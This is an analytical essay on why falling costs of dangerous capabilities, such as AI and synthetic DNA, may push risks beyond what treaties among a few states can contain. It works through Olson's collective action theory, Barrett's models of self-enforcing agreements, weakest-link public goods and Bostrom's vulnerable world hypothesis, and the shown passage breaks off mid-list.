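# Falling costs of catastrophic capability and the limits of treaties among a few states

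## The argument and the ideas it rests on

States have long used treaties to restrict dangerous weapons and technologies. Signatories promise one another not to build, test, sell or use something, and they often let each other check compliance. This looks most manageable when only a few governments could do the forbidden thing, but as technology advances, more actors tend to become able to do it. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to reach a given level of performance in artificial intelligence (AI). Cheaper synthetic DNA, which suppliers assemble to order from a written sequence, makes it cheaper to work with the genes of a dangerous virus. The worry is that treaties stop being able to contain a capability once it becomes cheap.

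A capable actor is a state, firm, group or person able to produce a given catastrophic capability, whether or not it wants to. A defector is a capable actor that does what an agreement forbids, whether or not it signed the agreement, so a country can contain thousands of capable actors without any of them being defectors.

### Four premises

The argument runs in four steps:

1. A few capable states can agree to restrain a dangerous capability, and can keep to what they agreed.
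2. A great many capable actors cannot.
3. Falling costs turn the few into the many.
4. Some risks therefore pass beyond what treaties can handle.

One can accept some of these ideas and reject others, and each needs different evidence. Bargaining theory and the record of past treaties help show what agreements among few or many parties can achieve. The claim about falling costs has to be tested by measuring the cost of each capability separately, and it would fail for a capability that still needs an input that only a handful of suppliers can make.

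The last step can fail even if the other three hold, because they leave out how much damage a single defector can do. If a catastrophe takes fifty defectors acting at once, an agreement that loses three parties still works, but if one defector is enough, the agreement has to restrain every capable actor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the second kind of case in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that some technology could make the ruin of civilisation close to certain unless the world governs itself far more tightly.

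### Public goods and free-riding

The first two premises rest on an older idea from economics, the public good. A public good is a benefit that its providers cannot keep from anyone in the group, even those who did not contribute (Taylor, 1987, *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*). Someone who takes the benefit but leaves others to provide it is free-riding.

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) quotes an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Two neighbours own a wet meadow together and could drain it. To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the digging costs 10 in total and a dry meadow is worth 6 to each neighbour. If both dig, they split the cost. The table shows the result for one neighbour.

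| | The other digs | The other stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| He digs | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| He stays at home | 6 | 0 |

Each man does better by staying at home, whatever the other does. He gets 6 rather than 1 if the other digs, and 0 rather than −4 if the other doesn't. Both reason this way, so neither digs, and each ends with 0 when he could have had 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of teaching notes, gives the same table in algebra for two countries that can each defend their region or only their homeland. The notes add that the dilemma goes away if the benefit to one country exceeds the whole cost. If a dry meadow were worth 12 to each neighbour, a man who dug alone would still come out 2 ahead, so he would have a reason to dig even if the other refused.

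Hume thought that two neighbours would manage anyway. They can easily know each other's minds, and each sees that if he fails to do his part, the whole project ends. Refusing then brings 0 instead of 6, because the other man stops digging too, and 0 is worse than the 1 from working together. A thousand owners can't deter one another in this way. Hume thought it impossible for them to agree, because the design is complicated and each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

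Restraint among states has the same structure, except that states contribute by giving something up. A state that gives up a weapon or a profitable line of research bears that loss itself, but the added safety benefits every state, including those that give up nothing.

### Why Olson expected large groups to fail

Olson built a general theory on this, attacking the common assumption in the social sciences that people who share an interest will act together to advance it. His standard counterexample was a competitive industry. All the firms want a higher price, but each gains by selling a little more, so the price falls and they all lose. No firm has made a mistake, because one that held back its output would suffer the same fall in price and have less to sell.

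Olson's central calculation shows when one member of a group would gain by paying for a good alone. The member gains if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the good's value to the whole group, *C* is its cost, and *F* is the fraction of the benefit that the member receives. If a good is worth 100 and costs 10, each member of a group of five equal members receives 20, so any of them would pay for it alone. In a group of fifty, each receives 2, so none would. The example divides a fixed benefit among more and more people, and later critics of Olson have challenged that step, since safety does not obviously run short when more states enjoy it.

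Organising also costs more as a group grows. Members have to find one another, bargain over who pays what, and staff a body to run the arrangement. Olson allowed that the cost per member need not rise, but the total does, and the group must cover a minimum part of that total before it gets any of the collective good.

Cooperation also depends on whether others notice a missing contribution, as it did in Hume's meadow. When one of three partners stops paying, the other two notice and may stop as well, and the first partner can foresee this. In a very large group, one missing contribution has no perceptible effect, so a member who stops contributing has no reaction to fear. Olson thought noticeability depended on what members know about each other, so better information can raise it, although he doubted that groups could do much beyond that.

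Olson drew on evidence from sources including partnerships, large corporations and experiments with small groups. His most striking evidence is that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions. States have to tax even though they can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and supply law and order that everyone needs. He also cited counts by the sociologist John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. A bank can create a committee and tell it what to do, so these counts are weaker support than they appear, but they do suggest that organisations that want something done tend to give the task to a few people.

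### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson did not think that size alone settles the matter, and he sorted groups by the incentives their members face.

In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the full cost alone. Olson expected that somebody in such a group would provide the good, possibly with no organisation at all. An *intermediate* group has no such member, but it is small enough for the others to notice whether any one of them contributes. It may or may not get the good, and it will get nothing without some coordination. In a *latent* group, no member would pay alone, and whether any one member contributes makes no difference to the others. Olson was confident that such a group provides nothing unless its members have some motive besides the good itself. He called these motives selective incentives, meaning punishments or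 rewards given to individuals according to what each has done.

Olson's theory therefore supports some parts of the four-step argument more strongly than others. It predicts that large groups will fail, but for small groups without a dominant member it predicts only that success is possible, so it does not imply that a few states will agree.

The alliance between two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, in Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) is an example of a privileged group of states. Each country would buy some defence on its own, and Big Atlantis would buy more. Once they are allies, the amount Big Atlantis wants for itself already exceeds what Little Atlantis would have bought, so in the simplest version of the model Little Atlantis buys none. When the model allows for the strain on Big Atlantis's budget, the split is less extreme but still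 lopsided. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, because Big Atlantis stops buying when another unit is no longer worth its price to Big Atlantis, regardless of its value to Little Atlantis.

Olson and Zeckhauser compared this with the 1964 defence spending of North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) members. The United States, by far the largest economy among the fourteen members they listed, spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence. Belgium spent 3.7 per cent, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7. Some members did not fit the pattern. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent the second-largest share, 7.7 per cent, and Turkey spent a larger share than West Germany.

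The idea needs adjusting before it applies to restraint, because Big Atlantis can protect its neighbour with missiles it buys itself but cannot abstain from a weapon on its neighbour's behalf. A group seeking restraint would be privileged only if one state valued the resulting safety more than the whole cost of getting every state, itself included, to abstain. That cost includes inspectors, payments to reluctant governments, and making threats and carrying them out. Little Atlantis also has more bargaining power here than in an alliance, because its refusal to abstain can spoil the result.

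Another of Olson's distinctions helps to show why. Some groups, such as a lobby seeking a tax cut, lose little when an outsider enjoys the result for free, and they welcome anyone who will join. In a cartel, by contrast, one firm that stays out can expand its sales at the high price until it has taken the whole gain from the firms that limited theirs. Cartels therefore often need every firm in the market to take part, and any single holdout can demand much of the profit in return for joining. An agreement to forgo a dangerous capability seems to resemble both cases. The safety it provides is like the tax cut, since one state's share takes nothing from another's. But if only one state has the capability, its military or commercial advantage comes at the expense of those that abstained, as the cartel's profit does when a firm stays out.

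### Why states are a harder case than firms or unions

Olson's large groups had remedies because an authority above the individual could compel contributions. Governments levy taxes, and trade unions demand compulsory membership. Taylor considers the most persuasive justification of the state to be the argument that, without a state, people would fail to provide themselves with certain public goods.

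States have no such authority over them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party, without its consent. For an obligation, the third state must also give its acceptance expressly and in writing. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. It adds that the rule is not absolute, but the exceptions do not amount to a power to tax.

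International courts also depend on consent. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the United States did not appear. The judges had to consider what its declaration accepting their jurisdiction covered, given its reservation about multilateral treaties. A state that has never accepted the court's jurisdiction in any form does not have to answer a case there.

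No higher authority can compel states to keep an agreement, so an agreement among them must, for the most part, be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving or breaking it. The economist Scott Barrett has proved that, under one set of assumptions, such an agreement can include only a few states.

### What the word "many" can hide

The argument speaks of many actors, and three different things can make them many.

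The capability may spread to more states, and each new one can sign, refuse, bargain or hold out, so the negotiation grows. But there are still only about two hundred states, they watch one another closely, and one state's breach of an arms agreement can alarm all the rest. Olson and Zeckhauser counted organisations of states among the relatively small groups. Even the parties to a treaty open to every state might form an intermediate group rather than a latent one by the test of noticeability, especially if inspectors report who is complying.

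The capability may spread instead to private organisations, such as companies, universities and criminal or terrorist groups. A treaty governs these organisations indirectly. The states that sign it promise to license, inspect and prosecute within their own borders, so its success depends on whether each government is able and willing to do so. If a thousand laboratories in three countries have the capability, the negotiation may still involve only three parties, because each government has the legal power to compel the laboratories within its borders. The arrangement is weakest where an organisation can move to a country that has not signed, or where a government quietly protects it.

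The capability may also come within reach of individuals. They fit Olson's latent group best, because they are numerous, mostly don't know one another, and one person's restraint makes no visible difference to anyone else's. The treaty works through national law here too, but police cannot inspect every home as they might inspect every large laboratory. Governments would have to either find the rare person who intends harm or control something that person needs to buy.

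A fall in cost can multiply the number of capable actors by a hundred without adding any parties to the negotiation, or it can add ten governments and hardly any private actors. The two cases call for different remedies, and the total number of capable actors doesn't show which one has happened.

### The questions an assessor must answer

A count of capable actors means little until one knows how many parties an agreement can hold and how many defectors it can survive. Someone judging whether a treaty can contain a given capability would therefore take the questions in this order:

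1. How many states can hold an agreement together when each is free to leave?
2. How many defectors does it take to cause the catastrophe?
3. How many actors are capable now, of which kinds, and how fast is the number growing?
4. Does the capability still need a scarce input that only a few suppliers can provide? If so, an agreement might bind the suppliers in place of the users.
5. How would the states in the agreement detect and punish a breach, and at what point would their measures stop working?
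6. Could a club of states, setting rules among themselves and attaching costs or benefits to how outsiders behave, move the states that stay out, and did earlier clubs manage it?
7. If the answers leave a gap, what can governments do besides making treaties?

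## Work out how many states can hold an agreement together

Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones, but he didn't say how many members are too many. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) compared two models of a treaty that no outside body can enforce. In both, the treaty improved little on having none when many countries shared a resource. Barrett worked out an exact limit for states in a 1997 working paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation*, which became a 1999 journal article, *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*.

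### What each state gains and loses

Suppose that *N* states could each build a dangerous capability. Each state either cooperates, by abstaining, or defects, by going ahead. If *z* of them cooperate, Barrett gives them these payoffs:

- a state that defects gets *bz*;
- a state that cooperates gets −*c* + *dz*.

Here *c* is what a state gives up by abstaining, *b* is what a defector gains from each state that abstains, and *d* is what a cooperator gains from each state that abstains, itself included. Barrett allows *d* to exceed *b*, since restraint may be worth more to the states that take part in it, but in the simplest case the two are equal. He sets the payoff to zero when all states defect and measures every other payoff relative to that.

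Three conditions make this a prisoner's dilemma among many players. A state does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do. Every state is better off when more of the others abstain. The combined payoff rises with each state that abstains, so it is highest under full cooperation, when all *N* states abstain. If the states play the game only once, they all defect and get nothing.

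Neither *b* nor *d* shrinks as *N* grows. Unlike Olson, Barrett does not divide a fixed benefit among more and more members, so any limit he finds must have another cause.

### Why a threat has to suit the states that carry it out

Governments deal with one another repeatedly, so they can threaten to retaliate if one of them breaks an agreement. In the simplest such strategy, which game theorists call Grim, everyone abstains until somebody defects, and then everyone defects for ever. A state that defects does well for one round but then gets zero in every later round, instead of −*c* + *dN* per round. A patient state will therefore not defect. This reasoning holds for any *N*, which implies that two hundred states could keep an agreement as easily as two.

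Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. Once the punishment starts, every state is stuck at zero and would do better if the agreement restarted, so they would all agree to restart it. A government planning a breach can see this in advance. A threat is therefore credible only if the punishers, acting together, would still want to carry it out when the time came.

A milder strategy, Getting-Even, can pass that test. A state that has defected for one round makes amends by abstaining for a round while all the others defect, and then everyone returns to the agreement. During the punishment only one state is abstaining, so each punisher gets *b*. If the punishers forgave the breach instead, each would get −*c* + *dN*. They will punish only if

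*b* ≥ −*c* + *dN*, which rearranges to ***N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d***.

When states punish one of their number, they lose the benefit of nearly everyone's restraint for a round. This loss grows with the number of states, while their payoff from punishing stays at *b*, so past a certain number they would rather overlook the breach. Barrett shows that having only some of the states punish doesn't raise this limit, because the states that kept abstaining would lose the benefit of the punishers' restraint and so would press for forgiveness.

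### Signing as a separate decision

Barrett's other model is a one-shot treaty game, which separates joining a treaty from keeping it. Each state first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whatever maximizes their joint payoff, and they always do what they agreed. States that don't sign choose for themselves and defect.

With *k* signatories, abstaining gives each of them −*c* + *dk*, and defecting together gives them zero. They abstain only if *k* is greater than *c*/*d*. Barrett proves that the number of signatories settles at the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. If one signatory left, the rest would no longer gain from abstaining and would stop, so the state that left would lose too. No other state has a reason to join, because the agreement already works without it.

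Every state signs only if each one is indispensable in this way. The other *N* − 1 states must do no better by abstaining than by giving up, so 0 ≥ −*c* + *d*(*N* − 1), or ***N* ≤ (*d* + *c*)/*d***. The two models give the same limit when *b* and *d* are equal, and the treaty game allows slightly more states when *d* is larger than *b*.

Barrett illustrates the repeated game with three sets of numbers:

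| *b* | *d* | *c* | (*b* + *c*)/*d* | Most states that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 150 |

Two states can always hold an agreement together under these assumptions, but three may already be too many. The assumptions are strong: all states are identical, each knows what the others have done, and their restraint is the only way they affect one another. Barrett notes that adding trade penalties can raise the limit.

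### Five capable states, then nine

An invented example, not one of Barrett's, shows what happens when a capability spreads. If *b* and *d* are both 1 and *c* is 4.5, the limit is 5.5.

With five capable states, full cooperation holds. Each state gives up 4.5 through restraint and receives 5, a net gain of 0.5 per round. A state that defected would get 4 in that round and −3.5 in the round when it made amends, for a total of 0.5. It would get 1 by keeping the agreement through both rounds. The other four would carry out the punishment because each gets 1 from punishing and only 0.5 from forgiving.

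With nine capable states, full cooperation would give each a gain of 4.5, far more than before. But the eight punishers would now get 1 each by punishing and 4.5 by forgiving, so their threat to punish is not credible. In the treaty game, five states sign and get 0.5 each, while the four that stay out get 5 each. An outsider that became the sixth signatory would get only 1.5, so it has no reason to join.

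Cheaper capability can enter this calculation in two places, and the effects differ.

**It can raise *N*.** If *c* stays at 4.5 while more states become capable, five states still sign and the rest stay out. The treaty achieves about 56 per cent of the gains from full cooperation when there are nine capable states, 25 per cent when there are twenty, and 5 per cent when there are a hundred. The simple argument predicts this decline, but the original five never stop cooperating.

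**It can raise *c*.** What a state gives up by abstaining is the value of the capability minus the price of building it. If the capability is worth 10 to a state and costs 5.5 to build, restraint costs 4.5. As the price of building falls, restraint becomes more expensive. The table keeps the number of capable states at nine:

| Price of building | *c* | States that sign | States that stay out | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all nine abstained |
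|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 22.5 | 40.5 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 2 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Participation rises because abstaining is now worthwhile only in a larger group, which makes each member harder to spare. The treaty is also worth less, because each state gives up more by abstaining. If the price fell to 0.5, *c* would be 9.5. Each state would then lose by abstaining even if nine did so together, so no treaty would be worth signing.

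A fall in price will often raise both the number of capable states and *c*. If the number rose from five to nine and *c* from 4.5 to 6.5, an agreement that had included all five states would then have seven members and two outsiders. If the technology also became more destructive, fewer states would join. Doubling *b* and *d* makes each state's restraint worth twice as much, and with *c* at 4.5 only three states would then sign.

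New laboratories in the same five countries would leave *N* at five but would probably raise *c*, because each government would have more laboratories to inspect and more firms unhappy with the restrictions.

### Why the largest agreements gain the least

Under the formula, whether a group of states is small enough to cooperate depends on what each state gives up by restraining itself, compared with what its restraint is worth to the others. No fixed number therefore separates the "few" states that can cooperate from the "many" that cannot. Barrett concludes that three countries are too many for some problems, while two hundred is a small number for others. Knowing only that nine states have a capability is not enough to tell whether nine is too many.

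Large agreements also hold mainly when there is little to gain from them. The condition for punishing, *b* ≥ −*c* + *dN*, means that a state's gain from full cooperation cannot exceed *b*, the benefit a defector gets from one other state's restraint. In Barrett's example with 150 states, each gives up 149 through restraint and receives 150. If each gave up only 10, full cooperation would leave every state better off by 140, but the limit would fall to eleven states.

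The gain from cooperating is the difference between what states achieve together and what they would do anyway, so it can be small even when the danger is large. Barrett's example is the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He thinks nearly every country could join it partly because industrial countries wanted to ban the chemicals whatever others did. A dangerous capability could fit the same pattern if most governments had no wish to build it. Wide membership of a treaty would then be weak evidence that the treaty was restraining anyone.

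In the hard cases, where each state is strongly tempted to defect but all would be much safer if none did, the model predicts that a few states will join the agreement and more will stay out.

### Does the result survive the criticism of Olson?

Olson's conjecture about group size has drawn heavy criticism. Barrett presents his result as a proof of it, so the criticism might seem to weaken both.

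The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that the effect of group size depends on how the cost of a good changes with the number of people who share it. They imagine a university department that shares computer terminals costing $500 each. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. Someone who buys one terminal improves her own access by a tenth in the smaller department and by a hundredth in the larger, so the purchase is worthwhile to her only if she values full access at more than $5,000 in the smaller department or $50,000 in the larger. Olson's claim that larger groups do worse is right for goods of this kind. But a bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and larger groups do better at providing such goods because they are more likely to contain somebody willing to pay. If one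 user in a hundred would pay to connect a computer centre to an international network, a centre with ten users has about a 10 per cent chance of being connected, one with a hundred has about a 60 per cent chance, and one with a thousand is almost certain to be connected.

Safety is like the bridge, so this criticism counts against Olson. It doesn't affect Barrett's limit, because that depends on whether states would carry out a punishment.

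Restraint fits Olson's argument better than a bridge does, because no state can abstain for another. Oliver and Marwell make a similar distinction about pollution. Cleaning it up costs more as the number of polluters grows, but campaigning for a law that makes polluters clean up does not. States can't take the cheaper route that citizens can, because they have no legislature above them to lobby.

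The economists Esteban and Ray give a different argument against Olson in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. Each member of a larger group contributes less, but that doesn't make the group weaker if each additional unit of effort is harder on the person than the last. Suppose the burden on each person is the square of the units they contribute. One person who contributes ten units bears a burden of 100, while ten people who contribute one unit each bear a combined burden of 10. Esteban and Ray prove that when the burden rises at least this steeply, larger groups are more likely to win, even if the prize is money that the members must divide.

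That result applies better to lobbies than to treaties. A treaty's members aren't competing with other groups for a prize, and a ban requires full restraint from each member, so adding members doesn't reduce what each must do. The result is more relevant to agreements with partial limits that each state could tighten or loosen.

### Can a few large states do the job?

Perhaps most states can stay out of an agreement, provided the important ones join. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) studied choices in which each person either joins a coalition that restrains itself or does what comes naturally. It defined *k* as the size of the smallest coalition whose members are better off than if nobody had held back, even though everyone else free-rides. Writers on international cooperation call such a coalition a k-group.

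In Barrett's treaty game, Schelling's *k* is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, which is five in the invented example. The smallest coalition worth forming is therefore also the largest stable one. Five states do form a k-group, so the claim that a few can cooperate is correct, but once they succeed, the others no longer have a reason to join.

Merging states into larger blocs makes an agreement easier to hold together, up to a point. Suppose the nine equal states merged into three blocs of three. Each bloc would give up 13.5 by abstaining. Its restraint would be worth 9 to every bloc, itself included, because it would supply three times as much safety as a single state's and each bloc would value that safety three times as much. One bloc would not abstain alone, but two would abstain together, for a net gain of 4.5 each. The agreement would then need two parties instead of five, and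 it would cover six of the original nine states. The third bloc would still do better by staying out, with a payoff of 18 rather than 13.5.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, uses this kind of reasoning to dispute the view that international cooperation depends on one dominant state. That view assumes that states cannot act collectively. Snidal's models show that states may even be better off as a group after a dominant power declines. Restraint may therefore still be possible when a capability spreads from one great power to three or four.

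Whether a k-group is enough depends on how much of its work outsiders can undo. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse with whaling. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough members to share its cost, however many others use the light. Whalers who limit their catch also need the number of unrestrained hunters to stay small, because enough of them can make restraint pointless for any number of members. A dangerous capability is more like the lighthouse if each additional defector adds a little to the danger, and more like whaling if outsiders can cause the disaster by themselves. In the whaling case, the number of outsiders matters more than the number of members.

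A core of members can draw in the rest if other people's precautions make one's own more worthwhile. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) identifies conditions under which a small "minimum critical coalition" can tip everyone else into investing in safety. Barrett's dilemma has no such tipping point, because an outsider does better by defecting however many others abstain.

### Later models with larger coalitions

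Karp and Simon (2012) challenge Barrett most directly, in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*. They study treaties in which states choose how much pollution to cut, and argue that the pessimism in the literature comes from a convenient assumption about costs.

The assumption is about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of restraint. Karp and Simon prove that if marginal cost rises in a straight line or ever more steeply, and each unit of restraint brings the same benefit, no more than three states will sign. By their formula, an agreement signed by three of nine states would capture about 15 per cent of the available gain. But they also prove that if marginal cost flattens out over some range, a stable agreement can have any number of members, even when the gains are large.

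An example with invented figures in one of their models shows how. Suppose a full ban costs each member 3.95 and gives every state a benefit of 1 for each member. If a ban is the only option, four states sign. Now add a half-measure that gives half the benefit and costs each member 0.6. A full ban among seven states becomes stable. Each member gets 7 − 3.95 = 3.05. If one left, the remaining six would switch to the half-measure because they would then do better with it than with the ban. The state that left would get only 3.00, so it does better by staying. The switch would punish a state for leaving, and the threat is credible because switching would be in the other members' own interest.

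People who draft treaties may therefore be able to hold more states together with an agreement that has a natural fallback than with one that offers only a ban or nothing. But this result is sensitive to small changes in cost. If the ban cost 4.05 instead of 3.95, each of the seven states would gain by leaving, and the only stable agreement would be two states adopting the half-measure. In another of Karp and Simon's examples, marginal cost rises in a straight line and then flattens, and a stable agreement among all nine states would require the line to become 49 times less steep. They warn that their results are not sufficient grounds for optimism, because such costs might be hard to bring about in practice. They also cite laboratory experiments that moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest version of the game.

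Barrett's formula is therefore better as a first estimate than as a law. It shows which quantities raise or lower the number of states that can hold an agreement together, but a different cost structure can change that number a great deal.

### Do states keep their promises anyway?

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly comply with treaties because international law has a norm of compliance. They pointed out that treaties rarely authorise sanctions and states rarely use them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

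In reply, Barrett accepts the first side's premise that states keep the agreements they make. The signatories in his treaty game always comply, yet only five of the nine states in the invented example sign, and no norm requires the others to join. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, similarly find with a separate model that full cooperation to provide a public good comes about only in some cases, even when everybody can write binding agreements.

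Barrett adds that a treaty able to stop states from leaving can also stop them from cheating. The worst a signatory can do to the others is to act as if it had withdrawn, so a threat strong enough to prevent withdrawal is also strong enough to prevent a breach.

That last step relies on his assumption that everyone can see what everyone else does. A government that withdraws from a treaty announces it, but one that cheats on a weapons ban tries to hide it. Other states cannot punish a breach they don't know about, so compliance with a ban on an easily hidden capability remains a separate problem even if every capable state has signed.

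## Work out how many defectors it takes to cause the catastrophe

In Barrett's model, each state that abstains adds the same amount of safety, so if one of nine states secretly cheats, the damage is limited. Some dangers fit this model, but with others a single actor can cause the whole catastrophe even if everyone else keeps the agreement.

### How separate actions combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Sandler's *Global Public Goods* (2023) also lists a threshold rule, under which contributions bring no benefit until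 their total passes a certain amount.

The table applies the four rules to catastrophes and supposes that 5 of 100 equal actors fail to do their part.

| How actions combine | Catastrophic example | Effect of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Summed effort | Extreme global warming | The other 95 still deliver 95 per cent of the cuts |
| Weakest link | A pathogen that can kill billions after one release | All safety is gone if any of the five releases it |
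| Best single effort | An asteroid heading for Earth | None, if one of the other 95 can deflect it |
| Threshold | Nuclear attacks on cities, if civilisation could survive a few but not hundreds | Terrible for the cities hit, but civilisation survives |

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has a chapter each on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. In a review of it, Anomaly (2009) observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to have much effect on the climate, so the rest of the world can cut emissions without them. Eradicating polio, by contrast, requires every country to succeed. One failed state can undo the work of all the others, so Barrett suggests that a stable community of states might itself be a public good.

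One advantage of weakest-link problems is that a free-rider destroys the good he hoped to enjoy. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide such goods less severely than goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Underprovision is most severe under the best-shot rule, where each person can hope that somebody else will act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments in which the players moved in sequence.

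This changes Barrett's limit on the size of an agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state gains 10 from safety if all abstain and nothing if any state defects, and that a state loses 4.5 by abstaining. A state that trusts all the others to abstain gets 5.5 by abstaining and 0 by defecting. This is true for any number of states, so free-riding no longer limits the size of the agreement.

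States' doubts about one another limit how large the agreement can be. A state will abstain only if it thinks there is more than a 45 per cent chance that all the others will. If it considers each of them 95 per cent reliable, independently of the rest, that chance is 66 per cent among nine states but only 44 per cent among seventeen, so an agreement among seventeen fails. If inspections convinced each state that every other was 99 per cent reliable, the agreement could hold with as many as eighty states.

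These calculations assume that every actor wants to be safe. Sandler expects countries with similar tastes and incomes to provide weakest-link goods well. When countries differ in these respects, richer ones have to help the weakest, and each would rather another country paid. Such help is no use against an actor that wants the catastrophe.

### The arithmetic of independent actors

Suppose that any capable actor could cause the catastrophe alone. Let *n* be the number of capable actors and *p* the chance that a given one of them causes it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The yearly risk is therefore

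**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.**

In the next table, *p* is one in a thousand. In the last column, the catastrophe instead takes ten successful attacks in the same year, and each actor attacks at most once.

| Capable actors | Yearly risk if one attack is enough | Yearly risk if it takes ten |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | none |
| 100 | 9.5% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 54% |

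A yearly risk of 0.9 per cent amounts to 59 per cent over a century. To hold the yearly risk at 1 per cent, each actor's yearly chance of acting, *p*, can be about one in 900 if there are nine actors, but only about one in a million if there are ten thousand. Each time the number of actors rises tenfold, they must be, on average, about ten times less likely to act to keep the risk the same.

A partial treaty can still be worth having when a single attack is enough to cause the catastrophe. If five of the nine actors were certain not to attack, the yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.4 per cent. With a thousand actors, restraining half would lower the risk only from 63 to 39 per cent, and restraining nine hundred would still leave it at 9.5 per cent.

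In the last column of the table, a catastrophe that takes ten attacks seems almost impossible with a thousand capable actors but is more likely than not with ten thousand. If the capability were spreading quickly, such a catastrophe could therefore become likely with little warning, even after a long record without one.

### When actors are not independent

Actors often respond to the same events, so their decisions are not independent. If a thousand actors always acted or refrained together, and each still had a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting in a given year, the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent rather than the 63 per cent for independent actors, because they would in effect be making a single decision. Real cases lie between these figures.

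If every actor believes a threat of retaliation, it can lower *p* for all of them. If it cut *p* to one in ten thousand, the risk from a thousand actors would fall from 63 to 9.5 per cent. But if the threat stops deterring them, *p* rises for all of them at once, and an average taken over quiet years would understate the risk at that time.

Copycat attacks matter a great deal if it takes many attacks to cause the catastrophe, but little if one is enough. If each attack inspires an average of 0.5 more, one original attack leads to an average of two in total, including the original. If each inspires an average of 0.9 more, the average total is ten.

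Actors also differ in motive. Suppose ten of a thousand actors each have a one in ten chance of attacking in a given year and the rest have none. The average is still one in a thousand, and the yearly risk is 65 per cent, almost the same as before. But a government that could identify those ten could remove the whole risk without restricting the other 990. The average can also change as a capability spreads, because the next thousand laboratories to acquire it may be more or less dangerous than the first nine governments.

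A separate problem is that an assessor who is unsure of *p* can overstate the risk in a given year by putting a single best guess into the formula. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to be zero for everyone or two in a thousand for everyone. The average is again one in a thousand, for which the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of a catastrophe among a thousand actors, but the chance across the two cases is 43 per cent.

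### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

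The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

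Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on nuclear physics would fail because students would guess the reason for it and foreign scientists would make the same discovery. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but some would always remain. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

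The danger of a technology depends on how much damage one group can do with it, as well as on how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, a catastrophe would take a great many successful groups. Most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that the world would count as vulnerable. If the same five people could, with the same effort, produce a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one successful group would be enough, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

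Bostrom calls these Type-1 vulnerabilities: *n* is very large, and a tiny *p* is enough. He distinguishes them from three other types:

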